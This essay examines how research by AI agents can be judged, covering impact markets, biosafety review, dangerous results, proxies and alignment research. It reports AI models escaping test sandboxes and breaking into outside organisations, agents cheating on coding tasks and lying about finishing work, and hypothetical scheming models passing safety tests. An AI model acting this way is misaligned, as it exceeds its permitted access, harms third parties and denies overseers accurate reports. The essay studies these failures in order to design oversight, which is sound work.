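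This problem came up in a debate over retrospective funding for charitable projects. *Impact Markets* describes the simplest version, in which a funder announces that it will pay for good things after people have done them. That does little for a project that needs money to start. In a more elaborate version, a charity offers a certificate representing its project. Investors buy the certificate early and hope to sell it to a funder once the project succeeds.

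*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that investors in these markets profit from good outcomes without paying for bad ones, and that this is hard to fix. Critics added that the market would also select for bad projects. If ordinary funders weigh benefits and harms, the projects that happen only because of the market will include many that those funders had good reason to refuse.

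Defenders compared these investors to shareholders, who can lose their stake but owe nothing more if the company causes a disaster. Societies accept this because people would otherwise take too few risks. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary ventures but weakens as the possible harm grows, and the critics were mainly worried about projects that could affect human survival.

One proposed remedy is for funders to pay nothing for a project that was a bad bet when it began, even if it succeeded. Supporters argued that funders know more after a project than before it and can guard against hindsight bias. Critics replied that it is often extremely hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a risky project was a good bet. In an open market, some buyers might still pay for lucky successes. The remedy also requires someone to work out what the risks looked like at the start, which is the same task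 hazard reviewers face, but the harm may already have happened by then.

Another remedy is to make backers share the losses. In the example, a penalty of just over 11 units on failure would make the backer's expected return negative, since 0.9 × 11.2 is more than 10. But the right penalty depends on the odds. If the chance of success were 25%, the project would still do more harm than good on average, and deterring the backer would take a penalty of more than 33. Only a penalty equal to the full harm would deter backers from every project that does more harm than good on average, and nobody could pay that penalty for the worst harms.

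Denis, Dony and Matt, who were running an impact market, responded by continuing their current contest but cancelling the one planned for July. They also promised to seek outside advice and to warn similar projects about the problem. The author's side of the debate wanted a stricter rule, under which work to set up impact markets would be funded only in advance.

A laboratory creates the same incentive if it promotes the agents with the best results and its scores leave out harm to outsiders. The earlier rule for deciding whether to run an experiment needs another term:

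*p* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *H*

Here *q* is the chance of harm and *H* is its size. Suppose the 500 GPU-hour run has a 20% chance of a success worth 5,000 GPU-hours. Its expected benefit is 1,000 GPU-hours, twice the compute it uses. If it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing damage equivalent to a million GPU-hours, the expected harm is 1,000 GPU-hours. Compute and expected harm then total 1,500, which is more than the expected benefit, so the run isn't worth doing. Checking the outcome would usually miss this risk, because 999 out of 1,000 such runs do no damage.

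### Hazard review in biology

Biologists have the most experience reviewing experiments for danger. Almost 50 years ago, the NIH issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Institutions that do this research with NIH support must have a biosafety committee. They must also report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, according to an NIH summary (2026).

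The most contentious reviews concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. They do this to anticipate how it might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. In July 2026 the White House replaced the existing rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research is classed as dangerous if it is capable of causing serious harm to society and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one.

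Borderline projects can still receive money after several rounds of review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might meet the definition.
2. If it might, the scientist and a review group at the institution, with at least five qualified members, weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work clear of the prohibited outcomes.
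4. A single independent body reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.

After approval, the institution must check at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared harmless. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years because of violations.

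Much of this system did not yet exist in late 2026. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the independent body, 120 days for agencies to issue guidance and 180 days for institutions to form their review groups, so the last deadline falls in January 2027. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, listed no NIH guidance on the policy. Projects that the NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

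The policy has gaps that matter for AI. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a US list of concern. An AI research agent could therefore design a dangerous organism without triggering the main prohibition, and review would begin only once a proposal included plans to make it. The funding ban also does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that take federal life-science money must screen all their work in the field.

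### Does a reviewer need to know why the idea should work?

Hazard reviewers ask what could go wrong, so an agent can often pass review without explaining why its idea should succeed. But in biology, reviewers sometimes have to consider the purpose of the work. The word "seeks" in the US definition makes the scientist's aim part of the test. According to The Dispatch, an earlier US policy did not require this kind of review for gain-of-function work aimed at developing countermeasures, such as testing antiviral drugs. Two scientists proposing the same procedure for different reasons could therefore have faced different rules.

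An agent can truthfully say that it wants to find a better antiviral drug without being able to explain why its method should find one. But the 2026 policy also tells reviewers to weigh potential medical benefits against potential harm, and a benefit counts for less if the experiment probably won't deliver it. So when a laboratory defends a dangerous experiment by its benefits, reviewers have to estimate how likely the experiment is to succeed, as they would in merit review.

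An agent's reasons for proposing an experiment sometimes also help reviewers see the danger. Suppose an agent proposes changing a protein on the surface of a bacterium because similar changes have worked before, but can't say what this one will do. Under the US policy, the test is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. If experts can't predict the effect of the change either, they can't confidently say whether it meets that test.

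Containment can make up for some of this ignorance. If a program runs on a machine with no outside connection, reviewers don't have to understand what it will do, as long as the isolation holds and someone inspects whatever comes out. They can refuse any program they can't contain. Containing or refusing programs is safer than relying on the agent's stated purpose, which it may have invented to win approval, as the prosecutors in Wei et al. invented evidence.

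### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations escaped from test environments meant to keep them off the internet. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models exploited weaknesses in surrounding systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. In another incident that summer, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

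Merit review would probably have approved these tests, because a company has an obvious reason to find out whether its model can break into computer networks. The useful questions were about containment: whether the models could reach the internet, who was watching, and how quickly someone could shut the test down. Checking the results could show that a model was good at hacking, but only after it had hacked someone.

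The incidents became the first test of how far the EU's AI Act applies to research. The European Commission's AI Office first looked at documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Formal cases could open that month or in January, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

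*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether the law applies to such testing. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes it. The Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to test their models in isolation, which supports the exemption, but the models attacked real organisations, which makes it odd to treat the episode as laboratory work. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from development as well as from sale and use. Whether a model was already on the market when the company tested it may also matter.

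If the exemption applies, the Act would let the company decide whether to run such a test. If it doesn't, the Commission can demand better precautions and impose fines, but a fine after the event has the same weakness as liability when the damage is large. Three per cent of turnover is a serious penalty for a break-in at a software company, but it would be trivial compared with the harm from an agent that shut down a power grid.

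### Results that are too dangerous to publish

An experiment that does no damage while it runs can still produce dangerous knowledge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

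Outside researchers normally check a claim like this by reading the method and trying it. Here, publishing the method would let attackers try it too, so outsiders have to rely on a few people with access. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This is better evidence than the companies' word alone, but other researchers can't examine how the agency reached its verdict.

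Checkers can sometimes test a secret method by its results. A sceptic could encrypt a message and challenge the company to read it, without asking how. If the company succeeded repeatedly on messages from different people, its claim would be hard to doubt. But this test works only if the weakness is already practical to exploit, and a successful demonstration would also tell attackers which algorithm to study.

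Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how the virologist Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen colleagues recommended publishing papers on pathogen research with some details removed. This proved unworkable, so they had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. By then the research was finished and several people knew the results.

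Secrecy is easier to plan before the work begins. The US policy lists dangerous information among the harms reviewers should consider, and its safeguards include cybersecurity and warning journals before submission. Similarly, before an agent starts looking for weaknesses in encryption, a laboratory could decide who may see the output and which outside experts could verify it in private. Otherwise the agent might put a dangerous result in a log that every other agent can read.

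### The price of asking first

Prior approval delays good experiments along with bad ones. Anthropic's August study used 48-hour runs, and 45 such runs would fit back to back in the 90 days allowed for an independent review in biology. The delay would be worse for agents that learn from each result, because they couldn't choose their next experiment until the previous one had been approved and run.

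Broad rules can also stop work that isn't very dangerous. In 2025 the US government paused 40 projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), and critics pointed out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused projects were on antibodies. Staff at the NIH's infectious-disease institute had tried to shorten the list by judging for themselves which projects were dangerous. The NIH called this inappropriate in a statement included in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, and said its principal deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list.

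The new policy applies to all pathogens and judges projects by risk instead of checking them against a list. It can therefore cover organisms that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to tell which projects it covers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who supports stricter controls, told *Science* that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibition (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

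Review can also be too permissive. An earlier US panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). The agencies that funded the research had decided which experiments the panel needed to see. The high approval rate could mean that those proposals were safe, but it doesn't show whether the agencies failed to send others that needed review.

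A rough calculation shows why one rule for every experiment would be wasteful. Suppose a review costs $1,000, including the delay, and prevents half of accidents. If an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, the review pays for itself when the chance of an accident exceeds 1 in 500,000. If the worst likely accident would cause $100,000 of harm, the chance has to exceed 1 in 50. For most small training runs on isolated machines, the chance is well below 1 in 50, while an experiment with a contagious pathogen could easily justify a much more expensive review.

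Regulators can reduce the burden of review without giving it up. The US policy allows a 30-day process for emergencies and for work critical to national security. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes new biosafety rules that would cover more hazards but remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. Random audits of projects that scientists declare harmless let most work go ahead while giving scientists a reason to declare it honestly.

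A laboratory with research agents can approve an environment once instead of reviewing each experiment in it. Reviewers would check that the machines have no outside connection, that the data contain nothing dangerous and that someone can stop any run. Agents could then try thousands of ideas there without explaining any of them. They would need fresh approval to use the internet, send instructions to a physical laboratory or study a subject whose results might be dangerous to know. The laboratory could relax some of these limits as it gathered evidence about the agents. If a run did something the reviewers had not expected, such as probing the network, the laboratory would stop it and review the environment again before letting any agent continue.

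## What can be done when results take years to arrive?

An agent in Anthropic's August study could train a model on its latest idea in about half an hour, and TasteVal's tasks return scores within a 40-hour run. But a cancer trial may need five years to show whether patients live longer, and many decisions have to be made sooner than that.

The first problem with delay is the money spent before results arrive. Suppose a laboratory starts one 500 GPU-hour project a week on an agent's advice. By the time it first learns how good the advice is, it will have used 500 GPU-hours if results take a week, or 130,000 if they take five years.

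Late results are also harder to attribute. Suppose the laboratory uses the new order of training examples in a product, and the product is doing well five years later. The order may have helped, but a lower price or a competitor's mistake may have helped too. A control group would separate these causes, but it would require keeping the old version running beside the new one for five years.

By the time the results arrive, the laboratory will probably have stopped using the agent that did the research. Even Anthropic's two studies, published four months apart, used different versions of Claude. A five-year record of one agent's results would be little help in judging a successor that works differently.

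### Measuring something sooner

The usual substitute is a proxy, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a proxy as a short-run measure that "may be informative about long-run effects".

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition for trusting a proxy. Treated and untreated people with the same proxy reading must do equally well in the long run. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the proxy, and nothing unmeasured to influence both the proxy and the outcome.

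In an invented example, past cancer patients whose tumours shrank lived 24 months on average, and the rest lived 12. Tumours shrink in 20% of patients on the usual treatment and 50% on a new drug. Based on the past averages, we would expect patients to live 14.4 months on the usual treatment and 18 on the new drug, a gain of 3.6 months. But the drug also damages the heart in 60% of patients, which shortens their lives by six months on average. This lowers average survival on the drug by 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months, so the real gain is zero.

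If the drug damaged the heart in 80% of patients, they would live 1.2 months less than patients on the usual treatment, even though their tumours shrank more often. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

### Combining several proxies

A second measurement would have exposed the problem. Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index to combine several proxies into one prediction, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out how it works. Researchers first use past records to estimate

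*h*(*s*, *x*) = the average long-term outcome for cases with proxy readings *s* and starting characteristics *x*

They then run the new experiment, measure the proxies, and calculate

estimated effect = average *h* with the treatment − average *h* without it

| | Usual treatment | New drug |
|--|--|--|
| Tumour shrinks | 20% of patients | 50% of patients |
| Heart damage | None | 60% of patients |
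| Survival predicted from the tumour alone | 14.4 months | 18.0 months |
| Survival predicted from tumour and heart | 14.4 months | 14.4 months |

The method rests on three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar groups, as a randomised trial does. Prentice's condition must hold for the proxies taken together, which becomes more plausible as researchers add measurements. And the proxies must predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old records.

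Adding more proxies doesn't solve every problem. Suppose the drug is harmless, but tumours in the old records shrank mostly in fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway. Shrinking a tumour would then extend life by less than it appears to in the records, and measuring the heart would not reveal this. Recording each patient's fitness before treatment would help.

The assumption that old records still apply is especially doubtful for research agents, because an agent searching for any way to raise the proxy may find ways that never occurred in those records.

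The surrogate index works well in favourable conditions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 experiments at Netflix to compare its predictions from the first 14 days with effects measured at 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. By a stricter test, the index would have caught 65% to 79% of the real successes. Conditions were favourable because the proxies were early readings of the measure Netflix cared about, and the gap was only seven weeks.

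Predicting the long-term outcome from early data can also work much better than maximising the early data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways for a company to choose which customers to target. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

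### Cancer drugs approved on proxies

Drug regulators have long acted on proxies before the outcome is known. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious conditions, based on measures such as tumour shrinkage. The manufacturer must then run further trials to confirm that the drug helps patients.

The American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports on the 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Seven drugs still had trials under way, and about half of the other 39 had shown a benefit.

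The FDA still gave regular approval to 63% of the 46, so at least nine drugs got it without showing a benefit. The confirming trial often used another proxy. Of the 48 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023 that became regular, only 40% did so on evidence that patients lived longer. Most of the others relied on tumour response or on how long patients went before their disease got worse.

Fast approval may be only part of the problem. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* covers 392 US cancer approvals of all kinds between 2006 and 2023. Researchers had shown a survival benefit for 32%, had looked for one but not found it for 28%, and had not yet tested for one in 33%. The remaining 7% had left the market.

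Waiting would have done harm too. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated the effects of early access for patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 patients received drugs for 90 newly approved uses before the final results were known. They gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. But fewer than half of them took a drug for a use that turned out to extend survival, and three approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained. A funder of research might accept a similar record if a few large successes made up for the rest.

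Favorable verdicts also tended to come earlier. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that regular approval took a median of 2.15 years when the confirming trial showed longer survival, and 3.70 years when it did not. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, which covers approvals from 1992 to 2022, found that the drugs that failed took a median of 3.83 years to lose their approval. Anyone judging the proxies by the first verdicts would have overrated them.

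### Citations as a delayed verdict

Scientists judge one another's work partly by citing it, but citations take years to accumulate. A model that could predict them from a paper's title and abstract would give a quicker assessment. The Scientific Judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* learned to do this from 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair were from the same field and published around the same time, but one had clearly more citations. The judge received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

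Training raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen3 version from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The improvement carried over to papers from 2025, after the training data ended, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The model also reached 88.5% when predicting which of two conference submissions had received better review scores. This last result is ambiguous, because the model may mainly have learned what reviewers like.

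The researchers then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, the Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. For each published paper, the Thinker wrote a group of follow-up ideas, and the judge compared each idea with every other in the group. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of eight, an idea that beat five of the other seven would earn 5/7.

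Three leading language models preferred the larger trained Thinker's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Much of this improvement did not depend on citations, since the figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the result has the same weakness as the proposal scores in Si and colleagues' earlier study, where the AI ideas lost their lead once people carried them out.

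Citations also arrive at different speeds for different kinds of work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to end up among the most cited 1%, but their citations came late, so counting only the first few years undervalues them.

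Suppose a conventional paper earns 20 citations a year for three years and 5 a year after that, while a novel paper earns 5 a year for three years and 20 a year after that. The conventional paper leads by 60 to 15 after three years, but the novel one leads by 155 to 95 after ten. A judge trained on the three-year counts would learn to rate the wrong paper higher, and an idea generator trained on that judge's ratings would learn to avoid novel work.

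*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* acknowledges that influential papers may receive few citations at first. Its test on papers from 2025 can't detect this problem, because those papers have had less than two years to collect citations. Researchers could instead train a judge on papers from 2005, which have two decades of citations, but the judge would then learn what mattered to science in 2005.

### Scoring forecasts as they resolve

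A laboratory can also ask an agent for forecasts that resolve sooner than the project does. Instead of predicting only that a drug will extend survival, the agent would give probabilities for whether the next trial will finish on time and whether side effects will exceed some level. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

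Recognising a good forecaster takes many forecasts. An agent that gives a 70% probability to events that happen 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. About 84 independent forecasts must resolve before that expected lead reaches two standard errors. An agent could reach that number within a year using questions that resolve in three months, but five-year questions produce no scores until the fifth year, however many it answers.

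Scoring each forecast as soon as it resolves can mislead in the same way as the first verdicts on cancer drugs. Suppose an agent gives a 90% chance to each of 100 events happening within five years, and only 50 of them do. If 20 happen in the first two years, the agent's score is then a nearly perfect 0.01, because none of the others can count as failures yet. After five years its score is 0.41, much worse than guessing. The laboratory can avoid this by grouping questions with the same deadline and scoring them only after the deadline passes.

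Testing on past questions is faster. If a model's training data ended in 2024, researchers can ask it about events of 2025 and score the answers at once, as long as the model can't look up what happened. In a test like this, the Scientific Judge's gains persisted on papers published after the release of the models it was built from.

This doesn't solve the problem of long delays. To test five-year forecasts this way, researchers need a model whose training data ended at least five years ago, and such a model is far weaker than the agents they want to evaluate. They could train a modern system on old text only, but its forecasting record might not apply to a system also trained on later text.

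### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that researchers could partly check within weeks but may need years to evaluate. Agents running on Claude had searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review.

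One report described a system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. An agent had noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Nobody could have argued for this find in advance, because nobody was looking for it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen beforehand, so they miss anomalies like this.

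Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last modified on 28 October, still describes the system's function as unknown. Anyone with the DNA sequence can confirm that the repeats exist. There is also evidence that they do something, since in published data from one virus, RNA copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and no one has shown that the system edits genes.

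Whether the find was new is in dispute. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts on a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking them deliberately. He thinks it more plausible that people guided the search to a greater extent than the company implies. Outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work. The dispute affects how much credit the agents' judgement deserves, but not whether the repeats are real.

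The system's value will take longest to settle. Anthropic notes that CRISPR also first drew attention as an odd repeat. Scientists reported that repeat in 1987 and turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, which shows how long it can take to learn what a finding is worth. But CRISPR is one of the most successful oddities in biology. Following up all 19 reports would test the agents' taste more fairly than following up only the one Anthropic announced.

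### Are reasons any better tested?

Merit review is more attractive when results take years, because the laboratory can't easily run every project to see which ones work. But an argument that a project will succeed is also an early signal of a later outcome, so it needs checking against that outcome, just as a proxy does.

There is little evidence that arguments predict the value of research better than proxies do. The NIH studies compared reviewers' scores with papers and citations, which are themselves proxies, and found only a weak relationship among good applications. Cancer researchers have at least compared their proxies with survival, and Naci and colleagues describe the association as weak to moderate. These studies measured different things, so they don't show whether reviewers' scores or proxies are more reliable, but they give little reason for confidence in either.

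A proxy is easier to test than an argument for a project. Tumour shrinkage means much the same in every trial, so researchers can check in finished trials how well it predicted survival. Arguments differ from project to project, so the nearest equivalent is checking the track record of the person or agent who judged them.

Choosing a proxy still requires reasons. Prentice's condition concerns effects that haven't happened yet, so early data from a new experiment can't confirm it. Someone has to use what they know about the treatment to argue that it affects the outcome only through the proxy. A pharmacologist who knew that similar drugs harm the heart would have insisted on measuring effects on the heart. A laboratory could ask for this argument once per proxy instead of once per experiment, and the agent that proposed the experiment wouldn't have to supply it.

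An explanation can also give scientists predictions to test while they wait for the final result. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs copied from the repeats direct the enzyme. If so, the enzyme should be active and interact with those RNAs, and scientists can test both predictions long before anyone knows whether the system is useful. Without such an explanation or a proxy with a good record, a laboratory has little evidence except the agent's results on faster problems. That may be enough for a cheap project, but the laboratory needs a better argument for an expensive one that will take ten years.

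## What can be done when people cannot tell whether a result is right?

Some research never gets as clear an answer as a cancer trial, which takes years but eventually shows whether patients lived longer. Suppose the laboratory asks its agent whether the company's next AI model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. The agent runs experiments and writes a long report that concludes the model is safe. The laboratory can re-run the code, but this won't show whether the experiments would have exposed a scheming model. Releasing the model might settle the question, but if the report is wrong, the harm could come before anyone finds the mistake.

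### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Domain | How people judge the work | Examples |
|--|--|--|
| Number-go-up | They check whether a precise measurement improved | Reducing a language model's prediction errors |
| Normal science | They ask whether the experiment was sound, the hypothesis fits the data and the mathematics is right | Biology, physics, most experiments on AI safety |
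| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Philosophy, forecasts of the far future, overall plans for AI safety |

Anthropic's two studies moved some alignment research into the first domain by fixing a score in advance. Carlsmith thinks people also judge normal science fairly well, because they can run experiments and use formal methods, of which machine-checked proof is the strictest. Disputes are harder to settle in fields with less access to these tools, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. In conceptual research people have neither tool, and their disagreements persist.

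Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental safety research early and use it to improve how people judge the rest of safety research. Many agents could test supervision methods, build tools for reading a model's internals, and study whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. People would then have a better idea of when to trust an agent's conceptual work.

The plan works only if people can do most of the conceptual work needed to start it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this, partly because the early agents need only match the best human researchers. But he concedes that someone must still combine the experimental evidence into a judgement of risk, and that doing so is partly conceptual work.

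### How errors could go unnoticed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could go badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next, and the research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming.

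Their argument starts from hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people systematically misjudge. A task without written criteria can still be easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Safety research includes harder judgements, such as inferring from a model's behaviour in a test how it would behave when it could do real damage.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts can be wrong together, citing the 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible aether. The example also shows that experiments can help correct a field's mistake. It doesn't show how often safety researchers misjudge evidence, which is hard to measure without correct answers to check their judgements against.

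They also argue that training on human approval increases the share of an agent's errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes nine-tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others, leaving 8 that reviewers notice and 20 that they miss. The reports have improved, but reviewers now miss 71% of the errors instead of 20%. Reviewers who judge progress by the errors they find will think errors have fallen by a factor of 10, when they have fallen by a factor of only 3.6.

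The danger is greater than in this example if training also teaches the agent to make new, convincing errors, as it did for the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' persuasion experiment. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They add that agents can produce more research than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

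Current AI agents sometimes misreport their work, but testers have caught them doing it. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing the work in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as the tasks get harder.

Finally, they argue that safety research lacks a safe way to learn from a wrong verdict. In physics, a false theory usually fails a later experiment and does little harm in the meantime. But if a powerful model is wrongly judged safe, a company could release it. They conclude that agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

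This argument is convincing for the final verdict on a very capable model, but less so for the research that leads up to it. Developers can try safety methods on weaker models, where a failure does little damage, and learn from the result. But it is hard to know whether a method that works on a weak model will work on a strong one.

A laboratory that knows its agents make hidden errors can also give all their reports less weight. Its opinion would then change little, and the main harm would be wasted research rather than false confidence. But the laboratory would have to know how much to discount the reports, which is hard when they share a flaw.

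### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that a model is not scheming and all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If a reader treats the papers as independent, the model looks very safe. But if the theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless, even if none contains a mistake in its code or data.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the laboratory initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and the model then passes all ten experiments. A model that isn't scheming passes each experiment 90% of the time. A scheming model passes 30% of the time if the experiment's main assumption is true, and 90% of the time if it is false, because the experiment then doesn't distinguish scheming models from others. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false.

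A scheming model's overall chance of passing one experiment is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

so a pass is 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5 times as likely if the model is not scheming. When the experiments rest on unrelated assumptions, these ratios multiply. Ten passes then favour safety by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500 to 1.

When all the experiments rest on the same assumption, the odds in favour of safety after *n* passes are

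1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 3ⁿ)

which can never exceed 10 to 1.

| Experiments passed | Chance of scheming, unrelated assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 1% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

When the experiments share an assumption, the laboratory learns almost nothing from the last five. An eleventh experiment that rests on a different assumption would lower the chance of scheming from 9.1% to 3.8%. Testing the shared assumption could help even more. If the tests cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%. If they showed that the assumption was false, the chance of scheming would return to 50%.

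Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a network diagram from safety engineering to record which pieces of evidence depend on one another. But the people who draw it can include only the dependencies they have noticed. The dependencies can also change. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out could fail at once.

### Human research has the same faults

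Human researchers also share assumptions, write to please reviewers and miss one another's mistakes. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields, though it grants that nobody can safely test a technique on a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors, but they claim that agents' errors will be harder to find.

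Ordinary review of human work sets a low standard for comparison. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the review.

Carlsmith points out that a researcher who reviews a colleague's work often has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. This evidence about the process partly makes up for weak checks on the output, but it is harder to get for an AI system.

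A fair comparison would put human and AI research on the same hard-to-supervise questions through the same review and count the errors that survived. Bowkis and colleagues do not report such a test. Until someone runs one, the worked example supports a warning about any body of evidence whose parts share a flaw, whether humans or AI produced it. The warning applies more strongly to agents if a laboratory's agents all run on one model, as is likely.

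### Agents' attempts at unpublished questions

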